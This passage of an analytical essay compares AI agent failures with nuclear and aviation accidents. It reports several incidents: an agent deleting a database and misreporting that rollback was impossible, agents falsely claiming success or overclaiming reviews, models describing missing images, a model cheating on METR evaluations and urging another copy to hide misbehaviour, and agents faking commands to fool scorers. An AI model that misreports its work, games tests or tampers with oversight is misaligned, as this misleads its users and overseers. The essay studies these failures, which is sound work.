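In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to Slashdot, Gupta was a product lead at a cybersecurity firm who was experimenting with coding by plain-language instruction. The agent correctly recognized that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent went ahead as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one file. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can give the file the folder's name instead, so each file may have replaced the one before it.

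Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. After several failed searches, the agent apologized and said that the command to create the folder had probably "failed silently" and that the files had gone to "an unknown location". A commenter quoted this apology in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the discussion Gupta opened as anuraag2601. The agent's correction was partly a guess, since overwritten files are not in any location. This sequence of events rests on Gupta's account and the session record he published. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have exposed the failure while it was still harmless. Attempts to undo the moves afterwards failed.

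The same month, Replit's agent, which builds and runs software for customers, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr. He had ordered a freeze on changes. SFist (2025) reports that he posted screenshots of the agent's messages, which described the deletion as a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and gave panic as the reason. The model generated this explanation the same way as any other reply, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

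The agent's more damaging error was telling Lemkin, when he asked about restoring the data, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, he then found that the rollback worked. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's own quick-start guide stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options (Fortune, 2025), and neither explanation requires a motive.

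Lemkin already knew what had happened and why. The false answer could have affected only the repair, and he avoided the consequences by not relying on it. Others did rely on it, including California Insider, whose *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still described the changes as impossible to roll back, although it also reported a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that the company had backups.

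Masad called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. These measures limit the damage when one of the agent's messages is wrong, but they don't make the messages more accurate.

An agent can also receive a false confirmation from the system it is using. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers asked an agent to return an item to an online shop and forged the network's reply to carry the standard success code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, marked the task complete without checking the order's status. The forged code resembles the spikes that the faulty unit on Qantas 72 flagged as valid. Many people would also have trusted the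 confirmation, although a careful shopper might have checked the order page.

Genuine evidence can mislead when it concerns something other than what is being reported. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a new version of a program as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had checked the old version, which was still running. Another agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request was unfulfilled. Checking only the test results would not have revealed the mistake.

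### Answers about images that never arrived

A model can also answer questions about images it never received. OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counted how often its models answered as if they had seen one. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, did this 87% of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did it 9% of the time.

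OpenAI classifies these answers as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. According to OpenAI, training rewards answers that look successful, so a model can learn to produce them even when it can't do the task.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote a wider range of questions, 200 in 20 categories. One asked what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kinds of instructions that testers commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

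The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose from a missing image 200 times in each of five medical fields. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, an invented diagnosis looks the same as one based on the photograph.

The GPT-5 result and the Mirage results may be compatible, although they seem to conflict. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but they switched off extended reasoning for some tests and asked about many things besides charts. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images. A low score on a test closely related to that training shows that the training worked for that kind of request, but not that it would work for a missing X-ray.

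Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are a poor way to detect the problem. Asadi and colleagues calculated

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with them

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (43.8%) without seeing any image. With the images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is about 0.71. Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. A small text-only model trained on questions about chest X-rays beat both the large image-reading models and the average radiologist on a held-out test, using only patterns in the wording of the questions and answers.

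The researchers' remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. That left 240 of the microscope questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The filter biases the remaining set against the models because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. The 15.4% therefore probably understates how much GPT-5.1 uses images, just as the 61.5% overstates it. The researchers warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute.

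### A measurement that the tested model disturbed

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this measures human working time and doesn't show how long the model can run.

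In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it put code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

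The result depends on how METR scores those attempts. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves four honestly, cheats on two and fails four:

| Scoring of the two cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| Count them as successes | 6 of 10, or 60% |

Using its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considers none of these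 figures a robust measurement.

The 11.3-hour estimate could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, or too high, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This was reasonable, though the benchmark scores came from the developer and similar cheating might have inflated them.

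This case is a borderline example of undirected error. The valve at Three Mile Island stuck for reasons that had nothing to do with the light, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits were aimed at the score. Training that rewards high scores could produce such behaviour without giving the model any goal beyond the task. But METR also reports that, in incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which is harder to describe as an accident.

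METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly open and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. It said it could become more worried if later models showed much less cheating, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### How often claims of success are false

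Several studies from 2026 compare agents' claims of success with the state of the system they worked on. Some count how many failures ended in a claim of success, and others count how many claims were false. A user sees only the claim, so the share of false claims matters more to them. It depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If an agent always claims success when it succeeds, fails a share *f* of its tasks and claims success in a share *c* of those failures, then

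share of claims that are false = *fc* ÷ (*fc* + 1 − *f*)

Suppose *c* is 80%. If the agent fails one task in ten, about 8% of its claims are false. If it fails seven in ten, about 65% are false.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which the test software could check the database afterwards. In 616 of the 1,730 failures (36%), the agent falsely claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. If every successful conversation also ended in a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false, or up to 11% if all the ambiguous failures are counted as claims too. The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a reasoning model from the Qwen family.

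Advani also looked at agents that operated personal apps, using older models such as GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023. Two of the agent designs sometimes recorded failure. When these agents failed and had recorded a status, that status was success 75.8% of the time. Two other designs recorded success whenever they finished, even if the task had failed, so their status was no more useful for diagnosis than an unlit valve light.

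*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested web agents on sites that researchers had altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text marked the task complete in 99 to 100% of these runs, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. The researchers chose the alterations for their difficulty, so ordinary browsing should produce fewer false claims.

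Misreporting is not universal. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot arm, claims of success agreed with an independent check in 54 of 55, 36 of 37 and 30 of 34 cases. Some models instead fail to report their successes. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes a model that reached its goal in 399 trials in a simulated environment but never reported finishing in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. A system trying to look successful would have no reason to do this, so at least some misreporting probably comes from misjudging the state of the task.

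Some agents skip part of a job they could have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a payment service's code before release. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file uncovered. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, and another 27.5% ended without mentioning the gap.

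The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 77%, but their users knew there was more to check. The researchers made the test demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. It had only five scenarios, so the 67.9% is weak evidence about routine work.

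Yang and colleagues took a random sample of real sessions between developers and coding agents, compared 435 reports with the records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The consequences varied widely. In a separate set of cases that users had challenged, one agent reported 14 unfinished tasks when there were 10, and another told a user that a database repair had worked when its code discarded every instruction. Overstated success made up 69% of the claims the researchers could classify.

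Correcting a challenged claim took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded running time, with a median of 5.6, not counting the user's own time between messages. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, relies on developers' complaints, so it also misses false reports that developers accepted. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problems it identified.

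### Using another program to check the report

Companies often give an agent's transcript to a second language model and ask it whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five kinds of instructions, measuring how often a judge rated a randomly chosen falsely claimed success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion, and rated admissions of failure as more suspicious than false claims of success.

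A much simpler program that learned from the words in past transcripts scored 0.83. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The program also depends on the wording it was trained on. Its score fell to 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse.

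Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model and a stricter method. Their detector, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, checks whether records from before a report support each of its claims. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a general request to look for such claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers scored the detector against their own annotations and guided it with their earlier classification of errors, so an outside test might give lower figures.

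The judges and the detector differ in how closely they compare the agent's report with the records. A judge that relies on the agent's confident wording can be misled by it, just as the user can. Even the detector works only from the transcript, so it would have had trouble with the forged confirmation from the shop. A query to the shop's order system would have provided an independent check.

### What the repairs achieve

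The simplest fix is to check the system's state after acting. In Advani's study, only 3% of failures in telephone support ended in a false claim, compared with 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop. In the telephone tests, the simulated customer could check whether the problem had gone away. Advani treats the link between this check and the lower rate as a hypothesis, because telephone support was the only domain with such a check, had only 15 false claims, and may have differed in other ways. The result fits the Replit case, in which the customer disproved the agent's answer by trying a rollback.

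Reading back works less well when it covers only individual steps. *RUIBench* (2026) tested interfaces through which agents control robots. When the interface reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% without improving task success. Each movement can succeed while the object ends up in the wrong place. A separate check, using only the last camera frames the agent had already received, caught 70% of one agent's false claims and 81% of the other's. The agents had the evidence, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had the drain pipe temperature, and checking it again was more useful than adding messages about each step.

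Adding more agents doesn't automatically provide that fresh look. When Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to hand parts of the review to other agents, the agents read more of the files. But if a review was still incomplete, the final report concealed the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Missing input calls for something like a validity flag. The program that sends a request can check, without AI, whether an image is attached and stop if it isn't. This check can't tell whether an attached image is blank or belongs to another patient. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tried to train models to recognise such images by contrasting the correct image for each question with incorrect ones. Across ten base models, the rate of invented answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped inventing answers about blank images, and the remaining errors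 came from images of the right kind but not the ones the questions were about. The models also declined to answer questions about some valid images.

Another approach is to compare a model's answers with and without the image, since an answer that stays the same probably doesn't depend on it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers, then tests whether the model's internal activity can predict those labels. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for reading heart scans that makes such comparisons while it runs. They report that it reduced the rate of invented descriptions to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy, although the models inside it still invented images when used alone. The method requires extra computation, and a correct answer may stay the same because it can be inferred from the question.

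To reduce such deception, OpenAI gave GPT-5 training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Deceptive answers fell from 61% with o3 to 11% with GPT-5 when web-browsing tools were broken, and from 47% to 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle. In conversations representative of real use, an automated monitor of the models' written reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. OpenAI estimated from an internal test set that 81% of such flags were correct. That share would be lower in real use if deception was less common there than in the test set.

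The improvement did not extend to every kind of task. Three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this training, took part in the file reviews. Among their incomplete reviews, 48% explicitly claimed to be complete and 94% were misleading in some way. Smyth and colleagues conclude that a narrow correction is unlikely to solve the problem. Another possibility is that the training taught models to admit when something blocks them, but that this didn't carry over to skipping a tedious file. The results can't show how much the training helped, because there were no versions of the models without it for comparison.

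Raw logs made most of these findings possible. Because the software had recorded every command, Smyth and colleagues could show that an agent had never opened a file. Gupta's session record let other people examine what happened to his files. Logs let people find an agent's errors without relying on its memory or summary, though they don't prevent those errors.

Logs of an agent's work are reliable only if the agent can't alter them or the software that records them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found that some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked commands. This was deliberate, and keeping more logs of the same kind would not have prevented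 it.

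## Whether the accident record carries over to AI

The expectation that people will catch and repair AI errors, as they eventually did in nuclear plants and airliners, depends on four claims:

1. Most serious AI failures will be undirected errors.
2. A system that fails without a goal of its own won't resist repair.
3. The failure will leave evidence that people can find.
4. Companies and regulators will act on that evidence before the harm becomes irreversible.

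The parts of this argument come from different sources. Hägele and colleagues report experiments that bear on how AI systems will fail. Carlsmith argues that accidental damage stays passive. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mainly defend the claim about companies and regulators.

The claim about resistance is the easiest to accept. The stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island did not stop the crew from closing the block valve once they decided to. But they took more than two hours to decide, so most of the disagreement is about evidence and institutions.

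Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system consequential work only after it has performed reliably in less critical settings. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. Their best real example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the market, while Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They attribute the difference to the companies' safety records.

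They are more cautious about evidence, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble social media. Harm is relatively easy to trace to a product when a vehicle crashes, but this is very hard for social media, where researchers still disagree about the harms.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also weakens the claim about early testing. The hospital software supplier Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis, so it did well in testing partly by copying diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals and similar organisations adopt complex AI slowly, but the case also shows that a system can pass an early test because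 of the same flaw that makes it fail later.

### Two kinds of error

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Three hypothetical thermostats in a room at 64°F show the difference:

| Readings | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
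|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 68°F | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 60°F half the time, 68°F half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 66°F half the time, 70°F half the time | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20% |

The last column is called error-incoherence. Repeated readings will soon reveal the error in the thermostat that jumps between 60°F and 68°F, and averaging four independent readings cuts its variance from 16 to 4. The thermostat that always reads 68°F has a constant error, which repeated readings will never reveal.

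To measure how much of an AI model's error comes from bias and how much from variance, the researchers gave each model the same task at least 30 times. On multiple-choice questions, a biased model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, while an incoherent model's answers vary between attempts. On programming tasks, they recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed. They compare failures dominated by bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

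### What the experiments found

In summer 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes that matter for safety, such as whether the model wants to survive. The team also trained small models to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

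Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared repeated answers to the same question. The longer answers were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherent errors, since a model may also reason longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

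Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but no better or somewhat worse on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that trend noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias didn't change. They point out that averaging may be impractical for an agent whose actions can't be reversed. For example, an agent that has deleted a database can't restore it by averaging over more attempts.

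They also note that bias and variance can be measured only where there is a known right answer, which excludes open-ended goals and hidden objectives, and that their tests don't cover cases where developers train a model towards the wrong target. The researchers worry that this error would become the main one as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue its target more reliably.

### Criticisms and replies

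Critics writing online objected first to the word "incoherence". In the experiments, it means the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can be high even in a very capable system. If a model's variance were 0.001 and its bias a thousandth of that, nearly all its error would count as incoherent, even though it almost always does what it sets out to do. A member of the research team replied that such a model would still be less dangerous than a consistently wrong one, because its bad behaviour would differ between copies and over time. The team agreed that the word had caused confusion and now uses "error-incoherence" in the paper.

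Another objection was that a model can be biased without having a wrong goal. For example, a small model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong probably doesn't know any chemistry. The objection is a serious problem for the comparison with goal-seeking AI, and the team's reply did not really answer it.

Critics also complained that the paper stressed the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, when in most experiments the incoherent share of error stayed the same or fell. The team disputed this count, but in its revised blog post it described the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Some thought the finding about reasoning length was obvious, because any model makes more mistakes on harder tasks. The comparison of answers to the same question partly addresses this criticism.

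In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) argues that the method misses a third kind of failure, which she calls epistemic drift. A model's answers stay consistent and pass the usual checks while gradually becoming less accurate. The formula would still count this as bias if someone had the right answers to compare, but organisations that use AI often don't have them. Kinne founded a company that sells a method for detecting drift, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

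She cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices authorised in the United States. It found that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, and that recalled devices were more likely to have had no clinical trials. This shows that approval missed faults, but it is weak evidence of drift, because a device recalled that early may have been faulty from the start.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on the models of 2026, but other studies have run newer models several times on the same task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task and reports how often they succeeded at least once and how often they succeeded every time. Subtracting gives the share of tasks with mixed results:

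| Model | Passed all three | Mixed results | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 10.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.2% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 15.6% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.9% | 21.4% | 15.7% |

Compared with their predecessors, both newer models had far fewer tasks that they failed every time and more with mixed results. This fits the suggestion that bias falls faster than variance as models improve, although repeated failure isn't necessarily bias, because an agent can fail three times in three different ways. The most common kind of failure, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Falsely reporting success was among the rarest, at 2.5%, which counts against the more alarming results on misreporting.

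*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured consistency by how many different sequences of actions a model used when it repeated a task. GPT-5 was right 85.9% of the time on tasks where it used one or two sequences and 53.1% on the others, so disagreement between runs was a useful warning. But on hard tasks, the scoring marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases wrong, and the study attributes about 70% of those errors to a model confidently committing to a wrong answer. In those cases, repeating the run would have made the wrong answer look more reliable, just as two iced speed probes that agreed persuaded some crews to re-engage the autopilot.

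*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents from 11 model families tended to drift away from successful methods gradually, and rarely because of a single early mistake. This assumes that the differences between runs are pure chance. If the finding is right, a monitor would have time to notice an agent going off course.

### Industrial accidents were often consistent errors

The comparison between variance and industrial accidents fits the record badly because the same conditions tended to produce the same errors. The light at Three Mile Island would have gone out whenever the current to the valve stopped, even if the valve had stuck open. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island saw the same pair of readings and cut back the same pumps. On Qantas 72, the second flight control computer repeated the first one's mistake. The Boeing 737 MAX's nose-down software behaved much the same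 way on all three flights with a false sensor reading. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, these failures look more like bias than variance, even though none of the instruments or software had a goal.

Air France 447 was a more mixed case. The iced probes were a predictable fault, and other crews had also distrusted the stall warning. But no other crew that investigators studied had kept pulling the nose up into a full stall, so that response looks more like variance.

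*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a definition that fits these cases better. It defines an accident as harm that people or AI systems cause without realising it, whether or not the same thing would happen again. This covers both scattered and consistent errors. Consistent errors can corrupt a diagnosis for longest, because repeating the measurement seems to confirm them. An AI future full of industrial accidents might therefore be harder to correct than the phrase "hot mess" suggests.

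### The case for pessimism

The opposing argument is that an undirected error, though it has no motive, can mislead for as long as it matters, because the people who need to correct it are using information it has corrupted. Their response may also make things worse, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut the injection of cooling water. The time to prevent the damage is limited, and an explanation that comes later protects only the next reactor or aircraft.

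Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, challenge the idea that institutions will learn in time. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They argue that similar pressures push all of them towards failure, and that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. The NRC's recorded repairs to displays that didn't work are a smaller example of the same problem. But the three cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid one.

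*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, favours resilience, or preparing to limit harm when something goes wrong, over restricting what companies may release. It also discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. If correction depends on that investment, Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends partly on governments taking their advice.

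### The record, accident by accident

The accidents allow a test of both arguments. In each one, somebody or something had true information that could have exposed the fault or limited the harm:

| Accident | True information | Who or what had it | How long it went unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | Falling pressure | Operators | About 20 minutes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Falling pressure, hot drain pipe, water in the sump | Operators and supervisors | Over two hours |
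| Birgenair 301, 1996 | Two working speed indicators | Both pilots | Until the crash |
| Aeroperú 603, 1996 | Radio altimeter, ground proximity warnings | Both pilots | Until the crash |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Two good air data units | Pilots and flight computers | The pilots used it; the computers ignored it for one sample at a time |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Pitch, altitude and engine readings | Pilots | About four minutes |
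| Fukushima Unit 1, 2011 | An estimate of when the fuel would be exposed | Engineers at the emergency centre | Over six hours |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | The other angle-of-attack vane | The aircraft, but not the software pushing the nose down | Until the crash |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | The other angle-of-attack vane | The aircraft, but not the software pushing the nose down | Until the crash |

The accident record offers some support for the view that failures leave evidence. On the 737 MAX, the other angle-of-attack sensor gave the correct reading, and software that compared the two sensors would have used it. The main exception was the spent fuel pool at Fukushima, where for a time nobody had a reading.

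But on most of these occasions, the people who could act had the true information in front of them and trusted something else, or couldn't tell which reading to trust. There could also be little time to act on it. At Three Mile Island, the crew closed the block valve about 20 minutes after radiation alarms showed that some of the fuel's cladding had burst. At Fukushima, the engineers' estimate came almost two hours before fuel damage began, but the site's director did not accept that the cooling had failed until about five hours after the damage began.

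The table probably understates how well people correct misleading readings, because inquiries concentrate on the failures that nobody corrected. The other crews in the BEA's study of lost airspeed readings came through safely, as did the Lion Air crew on the evening before the crash, and none of the 245 Australian stall warnings led to a stall. Most misleading indications do little harm because people have time, another instrument, or a procedure that works without a diagnosis.

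The next crew rarely learned anything from those recoveries, whether at Davis-Besse, on the earlier flights with iced probes or on Lion Air's flight the evening before. The larger repairs came after people had died or a reactor had melted, and regulators grounded the MAX fleet only after a second crash. The record supports the claim that institutions learn, but they tend to learn late, and a harmless incident often isn't enough to make them change.

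### Copies, versions and explanations

Correcting errors is easier in some ways for AI systems than for reactors and airliners, and harder in others. The most obvious difference is the number of copies. Suppose an agent makes a certain harmful error once in 10,000 tasks and does 20 tasks a day. One copy makes the error about every 500 days, and 50,000 copies make it 100 times a day. If each error has a 1% chance of being noticed, people will first notice one after 100 errors on average, however many copies are running. That would take about 137 years with one copy and a day with 50,000.

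Running more copies therefore increases the harm done by a slow response, but not the harm done before anyone notices, as long as each error has the same chance of being noticed. If the company needs a week to find and fix the fault, 50,000 copies will make another 700 errors in that time, while a single copy will probably make none. If the error also corrupts the reports that people rely on, so that the chance of noticing each error falls to one in a million, even the large fleet will on average run for 27 years and make a million errors before anyone notices.

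Repairing an AI model can be much faster than retrofitting the 737 MAX, though. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw or replace it for every customer at once, but it can't do this for models whose files people have already downloaded.

Aircraft designs stay fixed for a long time, so their past records help predict future failures. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours when the flaw in their software caused one pitch-down. If a system runs for *N* hours without a certain failure, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ *N*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in ten million hours therefore takes 30 million hours without one. About 14,000 copies of a popular AI model running continuously could log that in three months. But the calculation assumes that people recognise the failure when it happens, and a failure nobody notices counts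 as a success. The record also applies only to that version of the model, and *Claw-Eval* shows how quickly the pattern of failures can shift from one release to the next.

Developers can also study a failure by repeating it, which accident investigators often can't do. Nobody reproduced the fault in the Qantas unit, for example. With a saved model and a record of its inputs, a researcher can cheaply run the same situation hundreds of times and change one input at a time to see which ones mattered. However, a researcher can't always recreate the shop, server or database that the agent was working on.

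Repetition also mainly exposes errors that vary from run to run. To find a consistent error, testers need a case with a known answer, such as a question about an image they have deliberately left out. Developers can make thousands of such cases, far more than an airline could safely stage with iced probes. But someone has to think of each case first. Airbus, for example, had tested its algorithm against spikes, but not against two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

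AI agents are worse than aircraft instruments at exposing contradictions. In a cockpit, disagreement between two gauges is the main clue that one of them is wrong. A language model that summarises several sources may hide their disagreement, as when Wu's assistant turned a server's error messages into a fluent analysis of the AI industry. A reader of that analysis has nothing to compare it with unless the system also passes on its sources.

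*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety engineering in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to measure four of these properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world. It also warns that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, so an agent with a 99% success rate may be safe or very dangerous, depending on what happens in the other 1%.

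### What an irreversible catastrophe would require

An undirected error would need several things to go wrong together to cause a catastrophe from which people could not recover:

- It would have to affect something that people can't replace or restore.
- It would have to act in many places at once, or in one place on which many others depend.
- It would have to spoil, or escape, every source of information that people check.
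- The harm would have to become irreversible before its effects were obvious.
- Stopping the system would have to come too late, or fail to stop the harm.

A system can keep causing harm after it is shut down, even if it doesn't resist the shutdown. At Three Mile Island, decay heat melted part of the core hours after the reactor had shut down. Similarly, switching off an AI system wouldn't remove faulty code it had already installed elsewhere.

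None of the accidents met all five conditions. The containment at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive iodine, and no crash destroyed the rest of the fleet or the regulators who could ground it. The harm is usually independent evidence of the error, since people eventually notice a cold house, a melted core or a missing aircraft whatever the instruments show. This is a strong reason to agree with Carlsmith that accidental error is unlikely to end in human extinction.

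Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a smaller disaster is possible. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could cause catastrophic data loss. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and they recommend decentralisation. Decentralisation would help only if the separate companies didn't build on the same model. They make this point themselves when they argue against limiting who can build powerful AI, comparing reliance on a single model with the spread of Windows worms in the 2000s.

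*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their earlier essay, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the impacts may be gradual only at first. That is a fair criticism of using history to predict how much time people will have, but it doesn't show whether an error in a future system would meet the five conditions.

An undirected error could also cause harm by hiding a different danger. At Three Mile Island, a misleading indicator light helped keep the crew from finding the valve that was draining water from the reactor. Companies already use AI models to check the work of other models. If a checker has a consistent blind spot and the system it checks can cause severe harm, the checker's unintentional mistake could remove a warning that people needed. This is a more plausible route to catastrophe than an accidental error that does all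 the damage itself, because the checker only has to miss a danger that comes from another system.

### When a system has reasons to hide its errors

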